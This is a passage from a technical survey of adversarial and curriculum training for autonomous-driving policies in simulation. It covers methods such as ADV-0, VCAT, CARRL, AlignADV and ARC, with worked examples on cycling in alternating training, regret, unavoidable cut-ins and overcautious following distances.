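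In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, Adv-BMT reached a collision rate of 100 per cent, against 47 per cent for CAT. The 100 per cent rate follows from Adv-BMT's design and is weak evidence of what would happen to a driver who brakes. Adv-BMT's backward prediction also has to fit the new path into existing traffic, and it often fails. Its attacking car hit other vehicles in 39.1 per cent of cases, compared with 27.1 per cent for CAT.

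Adv-BMT filters out the least believable results with simple rules. It rejects cars that hardly move and seem to wait for the ego vehicle, and cars that turn with a curvature above 0.8. If the unit is radians per metre, this limit allows a turning radius of 1.25 metres, while an ordinary car needs about five. The filter would then remove cars that spin on the spot but let through many turns that no real car could make.

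VILTA, a method from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), uses a vision-language model to create dangerous traffic. This type of large neural network processes both images and text. During training, it interprets the traffic scene and directly edits the future paths of nearby vehicles. Earlier methods used such models only to describe a danger, and a separate generator turned the description into movement. Because a vision-language model has learned from much more than driving recordings, it may propose dangers that a traffic model would almost never generate. However, it does not provide the probability of these dangers occurring in ordinary traffic, so engineers need another way to judge whether a real driver would ever do the same.

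## Why alternating training can cycle or forget

The driving policy has to learn from an adversary that is still learning too. Most methods follow Pinto and colleagues and alternate between training the two. They freeze the policy while the adversary learns, then freeze the adversary while the policy learns, and repeat until the training budget runs out.

When one side is frozen, training the other is ordinary reinforcement learning, because the frozen opponent is part of the environment. The length of each stage varies by method. ADV-0 updates its adversary once for every five policy updates, while other methods train the adversary until it stops improving.

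During its training stage, the policy improves against one particular adversary. The next stage replaces that adversary with one that exploits the policy's new habits. The procedure doesn't test the policy against the adversary from, say, ten rounds earlier.

Alternating training is meant to end in a *Nash equilibrium*, where no other policy would earn a higher return against the same adversary, and no other permitted adversary would push the same policy's return lower. In a zero-sum game where both sides can randomise their choices, the equilibrium policy also solves the max-min problem. But alternation may never find an equilibrium, even when one exists.

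### A game that never settles

In a simple game, the adversary cuts in from the left or the right, and the policy must commit beforehand to one side of its lane. The policy avoids a crash only if it has kept to the side away from the cut-in. Its return is 1 without a crash and 0 with one.

| | Cut-in from the left | Cut-in from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Policy keeps left | 0 (crash) | 1 |
| Policy keeps right | 1 | 0 (crash) |

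Suppose the policy starts by keeping left. The adversary's best response is to cut in from the left, so the policy moves to the right. The adversary then cuts in from the right, and the policy moves back to the left. After these four updates, both sides are where they began, and the cycle repeats forever. An engineer who stops training just after the policy's turn will measure no crashes against the current adversary, but a newly trained adversary will hit the same policy every time.

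The equilibrium is a random mixture. If the policy keeps left with probability $p$, a cut-in from the left causes a crash with probability $p$ and one from the right with probability $1-p$. The adversary picks the side with the higher crash probability, and the policy minimizes that probability by choosing $p = 1/2$. By the same reasoning, the adversary also picks each side half the time. The policy then crashes half the time, and no training method can improve on that because the game has no other option, such as braking. An equilibrium gives only the best guarantee available within the game, which may still be poor.

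Smaller updates don't stop the cycling. If each side shifts its probabilities a little in turn, the pair circles around the even mixture without getting closer to it. But in the four-move cycle, the policy spends half its time on each side, so its average behaviour is the equilibrium even though no single version is. Fictitious self-play, the procedure that worked best for Ma and colleagues, uses this by training each side against its opponent's past average.

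In real driving, unlike in this game, a policy that can see where the other car is coming from can learn to handle cut-ins from both sides, since the two skills do not conflict. But it may still forget one of them. While the adversary attacks only from the left, no reward depends on how the policy handles attacks from the right, and updates to the shared parameters can damage that skill. The usual protection is to keep old experience in the training data. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* combines ADV-0 with several learning algorithms, some of which discard each batch of drives after use. Others draw on a store of recent drives, including some against earlier versions of the adversary, and according to the paper this variety keeps the policy from overfitting to one pattern of attack. The store is deliberately small, so old attacks eventually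 drop out of it.

### Instability in linear-quadratic control

Alternating training can do worse than cycle. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) studied it in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, using linear-quadratic control problems, in which the state changes in proportion to the controls and disturbances, and costs grow with their squares. Engineers can calculate the optimum exactly in these problems, so the complexity of traffic can't explain a failure in training.

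They found that greedy alternation can easily destabilise the system, making its state grow without limit. They also found that the method of Pinto and colleagues can learn a destabilising policy if the initial policy is not already robustly stable, meaning that it keeps the system under control against the permitted adversary. They proposed a double-loop algorithm, which nests one side's updates inside the other's. If it starts from a robustly stable policy, the algorithm provably converges to the optimal cost and keeps the policy robustly stable throughout.

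An invented example shows why the starting point matters. A car is a distance $x$ from the centre of its lane. At each step the policy steers back a fraction $k$ of that distance and the adversary pushes the car out by a fraction $l$, so the next distance is $(1-k+l)\,x$. The policy wants a low total of

$$x^2 + 20\,(kx)^2 - 36\,(lx)^2$$

over all steps, and the adversary wants a high one. The middle term charges the policy for steering and the last charges the adversary for pushing.

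If the adversary does nothing, the policy's exact best response is $k = 0.2$, since steering harder adds more penalty than it removes. If the adversary then pushes by 21 per cent, the distance grows by 1 per cent per step, and the adversary still gains $1 + 0.8 - 1.59 = 0.21$ times $x^2$ each time. Its total gain has no upper limit, and the car drifts off the road, so a single round of perfect alternation is enough to defeat a policy that was optimal against the idle adversary.

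If training instead starts with a policy that steers back half the distance, the adversary loses by pushing hard, and its best choice is about 17 per cent. Among the policies that keep the car from drifting away, the best reply is about 31 per cent. These two values are the equilibrium, and further rounds hardly change them. The game and the exact updates are the same in both cases, but training settles at the equilibrium only from the more robust starting policy.

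Neither the proof nor the failure applies directly to a neural network driving in traffic, where the motion is not linear and nobody can compute an exact best response. But the result makes it harder to dismiss unstable training as poor tuning. It is also consistent with Ma and colleagues' suspicion that their adversary had grown too strong.

### One adversary or several

A policy can also converge without becoming robust, because training against a single adversary may teach it to handle only that adversary's behavior. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) found that simulated robot policies trained against one adversary were highly exploitable by new ones. They then initialized a population of adversaries with different random parameters and drew from it at random during training, which made the policies more robust, including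 to conditions outside the training range.

In the cut-in game, five adversaries that attack from the left and five that attack from the right would leave the policy no side to exploit. But the population need not divide this way, because all ten adversaries train against the same policy. If the policy leans to the left, all ten gain by attacking from the left. Different starting points make them less likely to all move together, but the training objective does not reward them for being different.

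A frozen adversary is the extreme case of a narrow opponent, and in a comparison for ADV-0 it led to more crashes than using no adversary. The researchers tuned one adversary against the initial policy, with the same optimisation budget as ADV-0's, and then left it fixed for a million steps of policy training. The resulting policies crashed in 37.8 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 34.4 per cent for policies trained on unaltered recordings and 25.5 per cent for those trained against an adversary that kept updating. The policies trained against the fixed adversary did, however, complete more of their routes than those trained on recordings. These figures are averages over five runs with one learning algorithm. The paper gives no spread for the fixed adversary, but the standard deviation for the policies trained on recordings was 1.8 points. The three-point gap between the fixed adversary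 and no adversary could partly be chance, but the twelve-point gap between the fixed and updating adversaries is harder to explain that way.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

An adversary that keeps learning may still repeat the same attack. In *VCAT*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2024) blame this repetition for the disappointing gains of earlier methods. If an attacker is rewarded only for collisions and collisions are rare, it gets almost no guidance until it causes one. It then has a strong incentive to repeat what worked, so the driving policy gets a lot of practice against only one of its weaknesses.

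The method trains an attacking car and a driving policy in two stages. First, the attacker learns while the policy, which can already drive, is frozen. Once the attacker has converged, it is frozen and the policy learns to defend itself.

- A neural network estimates the policy's expected future reward in each situation. The attacker can then steer towards situations that look bad for the policy, even before any collision happens. The network does not need access to the inside of the policy, because it works from a guessed reward for reaching the goal, minus penalties for acceleration and collisions.
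- A bonus rewards unfamiliar situations. One network with fixed random parameters turns each situation into a set of numbers, and another learns to predict those numbers. The prediction is poor where the attacker has rarely been, so the size of the error serves as the bonus. As a situation becomes familiar, the error shrinks and the attacker has to look elsewhere.

The tests used three junctions in a simple simulator, each with one attacking car and one ego vehicle. These were the attackers' collision rates:

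| Attacker | Crossing without signals | Right turn with signals | Left turn with signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting position | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.6% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| With the reward estimate | 22.2% | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| With the estimate and the bonus | 83.4% | 23.8% | 46.0% |

The estimate alone achieved almost nothing, which Cai and colleagues attribute to errors in the guessed reward and too little exploration. Adding the bonus improved the results, but they did not test the bonus without the estimate, so it is unclear whether the estimate is needed.

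The evidence that the policy benefits is weaker. Policies trained with VCAT avoided a crash in 89 to 97 per cent of runs against an attacker trained by another algorithm. Policies trained against randomly placed cars avoided one in only 16 to 77 per cent of runs, but they faced VCAT's own attacker, which is much stronger. Neither group faced the attacker used to test the other, so these results don't show which training worked better. Against randomly placed cars, the VCAT-trained policies avoided a crash in 97 to 99 per cent of runs, but the original policy did just as well before any adversarial training. The experiment also had only one attack stage and one defence stage, so it cannot show whether the two sides would start to cycle if training continued. A more varied attacker gives the policy more to learn from, but alternating training can still make it cycle or forget.

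### What ADV-0's convergence theorem assumes

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* offers a proof that the two sides converge to a unique Nash equilibrium. The proof concerns a *regularised* game, in which the adversary pays the price $\tau$ for departing from the traffic prior. Write $V(s)$ for an estimate of the return that the policy can still earn from situation $s$. The proof improves this estimate over and over by

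$$(\mathcal{T}V)(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{G}\Big(R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]+\tau\,D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,G_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

For every action $a$, the formula adds the reward $R(s,a)$ to the discounted value of the next situation $s'$, assuming that the adversary $G$ makes its best regularised reply, and then selects the best action. Applying the formula to two different estimates multiplies the largest difference between them by at most $\gamma$, so repeated updates lead to the same estimate from any starting point. With the discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ used in the experiments, it takes about 460 exact updates to guarantee that the error falls to one per cent of its initial size.

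This argument is sound, but ADV-0's training procedure differs from it. The formula lets the adversary respond before the policy's actions are fixed, whereas ADV-0 trains the policy against a frozen adversary. In the cut-in game, regularising the adversary does not stop the cycle if the policy and adversary take turns training. With $\tau = 0.5$ and a prior that favours neither left nor right, the adversary responds to a policy that keeps left by cutting in from the left 88 per cent of the time. The policy's best response is still to switch entirely to keeping right, and the adversary then switches to cutting in mostly from the right.

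The formula also uses a separate adversary reply for each action, as if the adversary had seen which side the policy took. This gives the cut-in game a value of 0.28, while a policy that picks each side with equal probability earns 0.5 when the adversary cannot predict its choice. The repeated updates converge to a single value, but it is not necessarily the value of a game in which both sides choose at the same time.

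The theorem also assumes that each side optimises exactly. In practice, ADV-0's adversary chooses among 32 candidate paths using estimated returns, and the policy, a neural network, takes a limited number of learning steps. The paper acknowledges most of this, describing the theorem as an account of an idealised game and noting that the policy's actual reward leaves out the regularising term.

The better evidence for stability is therefore experimental. When the researchers extended training to two million steps, none of the five ADV-0 runs collapsed, nor did any run with CAT or ADV-0's untuned adversary. This is reassuring about the kind of failure that Zhang, Hu and Başar found, but it is weaker evidence against cycling, because average return can stay steady while the policy exchanges one weakness for another.

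### The harshest attacker is not the best teacher

ADV-0 also varied the temperature at which the adversary chooses among its candidate paths. A temperature of 0.1 produced the best policies. Results were worse at the harshest setting, near zero, and at 5.0, where training is close to random variation of the traffic. The paper's explanation for the near-zero result is that an overly aggressive adversary probably overwhelms the policy early in training, before the policy has learned anything general.

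This matches Pinto and colleagues' finding that very large forces made learning unstable. If a policy crashes whatever it does, every action gets nearly the same return, and the policy has little to learn from. But the improvement may owe more to the adversary's variety than to its mildness. If the estimated returns enter the selection formula unscaled, then at a temperature of 0.1 a path that is one point less harmful than the worst is about 22,000 times less likely to be chosen, so the adversary is still harsh. It differs from the harshest one mainly when several paths are almost equally bad, and then it varies its choice among them. This explanation would also agree with the results on fixed adversaries and on VCAT's bonus.

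### Limiting the attacker

In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) object to earlier work's use of a zero-sum reward and attacks at every time step. In their alternative, criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning (CARRL), the adversary alters what the policy observes but leaves the traffic alone. At each step it decides whether to attack and, if so, which acceleration to try to trick the policy into. It can attack only a fixed number of times per scenario, so it has to save its attacks for moments when a small error is dangerous.

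The adversary earns one point if a collision or similar failure occurs and nothing otherwise. The policy earns its speed as a fraction of a reference speed, minus one point for a failure. These rewards do not add up to zero, so this is a *general-sum* game. The adversary gains nothing by making the policy drive slowly behind a car that is further away than it appears, whereas in a zero-sum version it could.

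ADV-0, which scores attacks by the policy's return, takes the opposite view and argues that an adversary rewarded only for collisions becomes too aggressive and destabilises training. But both methods restrain the adversary, ADV-0 with a traffic prior and CARRL with a budget, and either restraint may matter more for stability than the choice of reward. ADV-0's reward is better if stalling and leaving the road count as failures worth training against, while CARRL's suits a malicious attacker who wants a crash. However, CARRL's reward makes the game general-sum. Such games can have several equilibria with different outcomes, and reaching one no longer guarantees the policy the best worst-case result.

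When attacks are rare, the policy has few examples of them to learn from, and ordinary driving could easily crowd those out. CARRL therefore stores attacked and normal experience separately and draws on both in each update, which also directly guards against forgetting. For attacked steps only, it also limits how far the policy's choice of action may shift between the true observation and the falsified one.

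At the default traffic density and attack strength, Wei and colleagues report a collision rate of 3.67 per cent, 46.1 per cent lower than the baselines. The reduction was at least 22.66 per cent in every case they tested. Under continuous attacks, which CARRL's own adversary never makes, the policy succeeded as often as the best existing methods and had 26.83 per cent fewer collisions. This suggests that the policy learned more than the timing of its training adversary's attacks. In all these tests the policy controlled only acceleration, so it never had to learn when to swerve.

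### Selecting the training traffic by its results

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lamarck's Driving School*, train without an opponent. They argue that engineers want training traffic to produce a policy that drives well afterwards, and that difficulty, risk and collision rates are only stand-ins for this, so they measure it directly. Their method starts with several candidate settings for the simulator, which determine the initial traffic, how the surrounding vehicles behave and how the environment responds. It trains a separate policy under each candidate for the same number of steps and scores all the policies in a common evaluation. It then recombines and slightly alters the settings that produced the best policies to make the next generation.

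The trained policies are passed on as well, so a new candidate starts with the skills its parent policy has already learned. This part is Lamarckian, named after the biologist who held that offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life.

The evaluation stays the same throughout, so the policy does not have to keep adapting to a changing opponent. A policy that has forgotten how to merge will score lower if the evaluation includes merging, and its lineage is less likely to survive. The best settings changed from stage to stage, each emphasising a different challenge while earlier abilities carried over. This rotation resembles the cycle in the cut-in game, except that the policy is supposed to keep what it learned at each stage. Ye and colleagues turned the pattern into a fixed training schedule that other engineers can use without repeating the search. The full search reduced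 performance loss by up to 25.07 per cent compared with the baseline, and the schedule by 19.13 per cent.

The search takes a lot of compute, since judging each candidate means training a policy. It is also greedy, because at each stage it keeps whatever scores best immediately. It can discard traffic that would have led to better results two stages later, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best overall sequence. It also lacks the worst-case protection that the max-min objective aims for. A weakness that the common evaluation doesn't test doesn't lower a candidate's score, whereas an adversary would at least be rewarded for finding it.

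## Unavoidable crashes, near misses and overcautious driving

An adversary that minimises the policy's return is rewarded as much for a crash that no driver could have avoided as for one caused by late braking. The policy can learn only from the avoidable crash, because an unavoidable one brings the same penalty whatever the policy does.

A *resolvable scenario* is a dangerous scenario in which at least one driving response avoids the crash. A traffic prior does not guarantee that a scenario is resolvable. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Attacks to Curricula* that a movement can be reasonable for the other driver and still leave the ego vehicle no escape. They argue that training on such scenarios makes the policy drive too cautiously or causes training to collapse.

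### A cut-in that braking cannot avoid

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 20 metres per second and another car enters its lane at a steady 12. The ego vehicle needs half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. To avoid a crash, it must slow to 12 metres per second before the gap closes. With $\Delta v$ for the difference in speed, $t$ for the reaction time and $b$ for the braking, the smallest safe gap is

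$$g_{\min} = \Delta v\,t + \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2b}.$$

The difference in speed is 8 metres per second, so the ego vehicle loses 4 metres of the gap while it reacts and 5.3 while it brakes. Braking avoids the crash only if the gap exceeds about 9.3 metres. If the ego vehicle were travelling at 16 metres per second, it would need only about 3.3 metres.

If the adversary cuts in 6 metres ahead, the ego vehicle hits it after 15.0 metres without braking and after 15.4 metres with perfect braking. ADV-0 estimates returns using one point per metre and a 10-point collision penalty, so perfect braking earns only about a third of a point more than not braking. Random variation between runs would easily hide that difference. Braking would also lower the impact speed from 8 to 6.3 metres per second, which matters a good deal for the occupants' safety, but a flat crash penalty does not reflect this reduction.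 A penalty that grew with impact speed would restore part of the incentive to brake.

Driving at 16 metres per second before the cut-in does raise the return. Over an eight-second scenario with no cut-in, the fast policy covers 160 metres and the slow one 128. If the cut-in comes at the start, the fast policy crashes and earns about 5 points, while the slow one brakes, follows the other car and earns about 99. The slow policy therefore has the higher average return once slightly more than a quarter of the training scenarios contain this cut-in. Such cut-ins are far rarer on a real motorway, where the slow policy would drive a fifth slower for almost no benefit.

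Slowing down early is sometimes right. If the other car drifts towards the lane marking before crossing it, a good driver slows down, and a policy that can observe the drift can learn to do the same. Whether a crash was avoidable depends on when the scenario starts and what the policy could observe before the crash.

### Regret

*Regret* is the best achievable return in a scenario minus the return that the policy actually earns. For a policy $\pi$ in a scenario $\phi$,

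$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\phi)=\max_{\pi'} J(\pi',\phi)-J(\pi,\phi).$$

In the same cut-in, a policy that takes 1.5 seconds to react needs a gap of 17.3 metres, whereas the best possible driver still needs 9.3 metres. For simplicity, the policy loses 10 points for a crash, and nothing else affects the score.

| Gap at the cut-in | Policy's return | Best achievable return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | −10 | −10 | 0 |
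| 12 m | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| 30 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises the return scores the 6-metre and 12-metre gaps equally. One that maximises regret chooses the 12-metre gap, where a better driver would have avoided the crash. The unavoidable crash at 6 metres has zero regret, as does the harmless cut-in at 30 metres. As the policy learns to react faster, the range of gaps with regret shrinks, and the adversary has to search for a different weakness.

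Regret also exposes overcautious driving. If the score again includes progress, the policy that always drives at 16 metres per second has a regret of 32 points in a scenario without any danger, because a faster driver would have covered 32 metres more. An adversary that maximises regret would give this policy a clear road.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) used regret to train an adversary in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Their method, PAIRED, trains an adversary that designs environments and two policies that attempt each one. The protagonist is the policy the method is meant to produce, and the antagonist is there for comparison. The adversary and the antagonist are rewarded with the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, and the protagonist with the negative of that difference. The adversary gains nothing from an environment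 that defeats both policies or that both handle equally well, so it learns to design environments that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. The researchers tested PAIRED on maze navigation, where an adversary that only minimises the return can wall off the goal.

The antagonist's return stands in for the best achievable return, which nobody can calculate in realistic traffic because that would require searching every possible way of driving the scene, including how the other road users would respond to each one. The antagonist's return is only a lower bound on that best return. If neither the antagonist nor the policy being trained has learned to swerve, the estimated regret is zero in a scene that demands swerving, and the adversary gets no reward for creating it.

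The best return also depends on what the driver knows. A driver who knew about the 6-metre cut-in beforehand could start braking half a second before the other car crossed the line. By the time of the cut-in, the ego vehicle would have slowed to 17 metres per second with a gap of 6.75 metres, and would need only 2.1 metres of that gap to finish slowing down. A driver who can react only after the car has crossed cannot avoid the crash. Measuring regret against the driver who knew beforehand would therefore penalise the policy for not predicting the cut-in.

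### Testing each attack with an expert driver

AlignADV, the method of Mei and colleagues, uses a hand-written expert in place of the unknown best driver. Like CAT and ADV-0, it starts from DenseTNT's 32 candidate paths. The expert drives the scene in closed loop against each path. A path counts as resolvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85 per cent of its own route.

Unlike the driving policy, the expert reads the exact future positions of all other vehicles from the simulator. It predicts its own future position with a simple motion model. If its outline is about to overlap another vehicle's in front or at the side, it brakes as hard as it can. If a car is approaching fast from behind and the road ahead is clear, it accelerates. Otherwise it aims for the 75th percentile of nearby vehicles' speeds, slows for junctions and stops at red lights.

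The method uses these results as preferences to tune the traffic model, with the same technique that ADV-0 uses to make its adversary more dangerous. In each pair, the preferred path is one that the expert survived, and the other is one that it did not. Scenes in which the expert survived all 32 paths provide no pairs. If it survived none, the method prefers paths on which the expert got further before failing. CAT's formula makes the scenes dangerous afterwards, by picking the path most likely to end in a collision with the current policy.

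Tuning reduced the number of generated paths against which the expert failed from 606 (3.95 per cent) to 20 (0.13 per cent). The attacks stayed about as dangerous: the average minimum time to collision (the time left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction) went from 0.582 to 0.577 seconds. The variety of paths hardly changed. In the examples Mei and colleagues illustrate, cars that had swerved straight into the side of the ego vehicle now cut in aggressively, turned left across its path or squeezed alongside it.

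Unresolvable paths were thus a small minority even before the tuning. However, these rates describe the paths the model proposes, and the selection step then favours collisions. Unresolvable paths therefore probably made up a larger share of the attacks the policy faced.

### When the expert fails but another driver would not

The expert steers only to follow the lane, so it never swerves around an obstacle. Suppose a car pulls out from the roadside and stops immediately in front of an ego vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second. With the same reaction time and braking as before, the ego vehicle needs about 43 metres to stop. To pass the car, it has to move roughly 2 metres sideways, which takes one second at a lateral acceleration of 4 metres per second squared. Including the reaction time, swerving takes about 30 metres, and a little more in practice because a vehicle cannot start and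 finish a turn instantly. If the car stops 35 metres ahead and the next lane is free, the ego vehicle can avoid a crash only by swerving.

AlignADV would label this scene unresolvable unless the expert's foresight allowed it to brake early enough. The tuning would then make such scenes less likely, and the driving policy, which can steer, would get less practice at the manoeuvre it needs. The adversary would also be poor at revealing this weakness in the policy, because it would rarely generate such scenes.

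The 85 per cent threshold can cause a similar error. In the 12-metre cut-in, a perfect driver slows down and follows the other car, covering about 105 of the 160 metres it would otherwise have driven in eight seconds. If the expert has to finish its route in that time, it fails the test even though it avoided the crash.

The expert's foresight causes the opposite error. The expert can brake for a cut-in before there is any sign of one, so scenes labelled "resolvable" may include some that no driver without that foresight could survive. Mei and colleagues, who also consider the expert's quality, suggest replacing it with a group of more advanced drivers. Including a driver that can swerve would correct the first error, but the error caused by foresight would remain unless the drivers were restricted to the policy's own observations.

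Human drivers are another possible standard. IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026) describes a model from the Delft University of Technology and Waymo that predicts how people brake and swerve to avoid collisions. The researchers gave it the same information as human drivers and compared the two in three situations: a car ahead brakes suddenly, an oncoming car enters the lane, and a car fails to yield. Waymo already uses the model to compare its vehicles with people. In training, such a model could label scenes by whether an ordinary driver would have avoided the crash, though a driving policy may still usefully train on scenes that are too fast for human reflexes.

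### Matching the danger to the policy

Training on a resolvable scene can still waste time if the policy already handles it. AlignADV therefore predicts how likely the current policy is to succeed in each scene and selects the harder ones more often.

To describe the policy, the method records its acceleration and steering in 149 fixed traffic situations. Mei and colleagues call the resulting list of 298 numbers a *behavioural fingerprint*. A neural network estimates the policy's probability of success in a scene from this fingerprint, 20 moments from an earlier drive through the scene, the actions the current policy would take at those moments, and several estimates of the return that would follow. The network learns from the recorded successes and failures of policies saved at different stages of training, and it stays fixed while the new policy trains.

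It predicts success or failure correctly 72.9 per cent of the time. The most confident tenth of its failure predictions are correct in 88.5 per cent of cases, which matters more for finding hard scenes. Removing the fingerprint lowers these figures only slightly, to 72.8 and 87.4 per cent.

During training, the method selects each scene with a probability proportional to its predicted chance of failure. A scene with a predicted failure rate of 80 per cent comes up four times as often as one with 20 per cent. The method updates these predictions every 25,000 steps. It also adds new attacks as training goes on, from almost none at first to nine scenarios in ten from the halfway point. It keeps at most five attacks for each original scene.

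An impossible scene has zero regret, but this rule gives it almost the highest possible weight because its predicted success rate is close to zero. The curriculum therefore relies on the expert to remove such scenes beforehand, and any that the expert wrongly passed would come up repeatedly.

Mei and colleagues trained policies on 382 Waymo recordings and tested them on 98 others, both unaltered and with an adversarial car. Here, CAT means training on attacks that no expert has checked.

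| Training traffic | Selection of scenes | Crashes, ordinary | Route completed, ordinary | Crashes, attacked | Route completed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Random | 18.65% | 73.69% | 40.31% | 65.77% |
| CAT | Random | 15.95% | 75.73% | 35.77% | 67.68% |
| Resolvable attacks | Random | 14.79% | 77.84% | 33.27% | 70.10% |
| Resolvable attacks | Fixed difficulty score | 14.70% | 74.47% | 35.50% | 66.21% |
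| Resolvable attacks | Past results | 14.85% | 77.13% | 34.97% | 69.22% |
| Resolvable attacks | Predicted success | 11.80% | 79.30% | 31.37% | 71.66% |

Removing unresolvable attacks lowered the crash rate in ordinary traffic by 1.2 percentage points, roughly one of the 98 test scenes. The standard deviations were 1.3 points for CAT and 2.6 for the resolvable attacks, so that difference could be due to chance. The 2.5-point improvement under attack is a little more convincing. Most of the improvement in ordinary traffic came from the predictor, which lowered the crash rate by another 3 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the combined method than for the claim that unavoidable crashes were the main obstacle.

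The policy trained with CAT needed 950,002 steps to bring its crash rate in ordinary traffic below 16 per cent. With resolvable attacks and random selection, this took 692,842 steps, and with the full method it took 564,274, which is 40.6 per cent fewer than with CAT. This was the largest reported reduction, compared with 32.1 per cent for the target of 75 per cent route completion and 30.9 per cent for the crash target under attack. Policies trained with the other two ways of selecting scenes reached the first target later than with random selection, so a poor curriculum can make training slower than having no curriculum.

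These step counts leave out the preparation. The expert has to drive every candidate path, the predictor needs saved policies from earlier training runs, and two of its inputs come from already trained expert policies. A team that trains many policies can spread this work across them, but for a single policy the total saving may be much smaller or disappear.

Other researchers are also trying to control the danger instead of maximising it. *Ci Liang Makes Significant Progress in Adaptive Adversarial Training for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Ci and Xu, 2026) describes GA2AD, a framework from the Harbin Institute of Technology that generates high-risk encounters for training in a controlled way.

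### Near misses and the seesaw problem

The policy's own near misses are another source of resolvable scenes. If the ego vehicle gets through a dangerous situation without crashing, no expert is needed to establish that a crash was avoidable. The drive also contains the successful response, which the learning algorithm can compare with failures in similar situations.

A University of Michigan team, with researchers from Tsinghua University, based a training method on this idea and published it in *Nature Communications* as *Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Henry Liu, who directs Michigan's test facility Mcity, calls this stagnation the "seesaw problem" in University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*. Engineers find a fault and train the policy on simulated variations of it, but later another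 side of the same fault appears, or an entirely new one. This resembles the forgetting that can occur in alternating training, but it can arise without a learning adversary when engineers keep retraining the policy on its latest failures.

Liu argues that training on crashes and near misses together works better than the usual reaction of adding more crash data, and says that near misses occur a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated testing. If one piece of driving in a million contained a crash, an update on 4,000 random pieces would still include about four near misses, giving the learning algorithm far more to learn from. Near misses may also ease the seesaw problem, because they keep the policy practising dangers it can already handle, whereas a collection of crashes contains only situations it got wrong.

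Dense learning generates dangerous situations in simulation and prioritizes them in training, according to the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's *Self-driving cars*. The name recalls the group's earlier work on testing, which removed uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. Like adversarial training, dense learning aims to fill the training data with dangerous situations, but selecting useful experience matters more than the strength of an opponent.

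The team then tested the approach at Mcity, and University of Michigan Engineering reports a 90 per cent improvement in the vehicle's safety performance. The announcement does not name the baseline or define safety performance. A 90 per cent cut in crashes would be a very different achievement for an algorithm that crashed in one run out of ten than for one that crashed once in a million miles. The baseline could also be either the policy before retraining or one trained for equally long on crashes alone, and only the second comparison would isolate the value of near misses. The result is encouraging because it comes from a test track, where most of the methods described so far have never been tested, but it cannot be ranked against AlignADV's 26 per cent reduction in crashes relative to CAT.

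### The price in ordinary driving

The clearest case of overcautious driving comes from a motorway experiment in *ARC* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2021). *ARC* started with a policy that had learned to follow another car at a time gap of about two seconds by imitating a simulated expert driver. The adversary drove the car in front. To keep every collision avoidable, *ARC* limited that car's acceleration to between −6 and 2 metres per second squared and its speed to between 12 and 30 metres per second. This is simpler than using an expert to ensure that collisions are avoidable, but it requires a scenario simple enough to analyse beforehand.

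The policy trained against one frozen adversary dropped back to an average of 585 metres behind the other car, a gap of 21 seconds. It never crashed, either in ordinary driving or against new adversaries. By crash rate alone it was the best policy in the study, but it would be useless on a real motorway. It became overcautious even though all the attacks were meant to be avoidable, so removing impossible scenes does not by itself prevent overcaution. The policy could avoid crashes by leaving a very large gap, and the training reward included nothing for keeping up with traffic.

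Their remedy was *distillation*, a penalty for departing from the original policy. At every step, training compares the new policy's action $a^P$ with the action $a^{IL}$ that the original would have taken in the same situation, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_P=-\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\lambda\,\lVert a^P-a^{IL}\rVert.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss that the adversary learns to reduce and the driving policy learns to increase, and $\lambda$ controls the size of the penalty for departing from the original. The researchers also let the adversaries keep learning and used up to 50 of them in parallel. For the last column of the table, they trained five new adversaries against each finished policy.

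| Training | Average time gap, ordinary driving | Collisions, ordinary driving | Collisions against new adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 1.99 s | 0 | 800 |
| One frozen adversary, no distillation | 21.08 s | 0 | 0 |
| One frozen adversary, distillation | 3.30 s | 55 | 2,490 |
| One learning adversary, distillation | 2.02 s | 0 | 1,150 |
| 25 learning adversaries, distillation | 1.99 s | 0 | 78 |
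| 50 learning adversaries, distillation | 1.99 s | 0 | 320 |

With 25 adversaries, collisions fell by 90.25 per cent and ordinary driving hardly changed. The policy trained with distillation against a frozen adversary crashed even in ordinary driving, so distillation alone was not enough. Results were worse with 50 adversaries than with 25, perhaps because the fixed training budget left too little training for each one. Kuutti and colleagues did not test the learning adversaries without distillation, so it is unclear how much of the good ordinary driving is due to distillation and how much to the more varied adversaries.

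Distillation also requires an original policy worth preserving. The penalty applies in dangerous moments too, where the original's action may be the mistake that training should correct, so $\lambda$ has to be small enough to allow a different response there. In ARC, the policy controlled only the speed of a car following one other car, and the experiment took place entirely in simulation.

Other results are mixed. Ma and colleagues' best policy lost a little efficiency, while VCAT's policies lost none against randomly placed cars. In Mei and colleagues' experiment, even policies trained on CAT's unchecked attacks crashed less and completed more of the route in ordinary driving than policies trained on log replay. This is some evidence against their argument that unresolvable attacks make a policy overcautious, at least at the rate CAT produced them.

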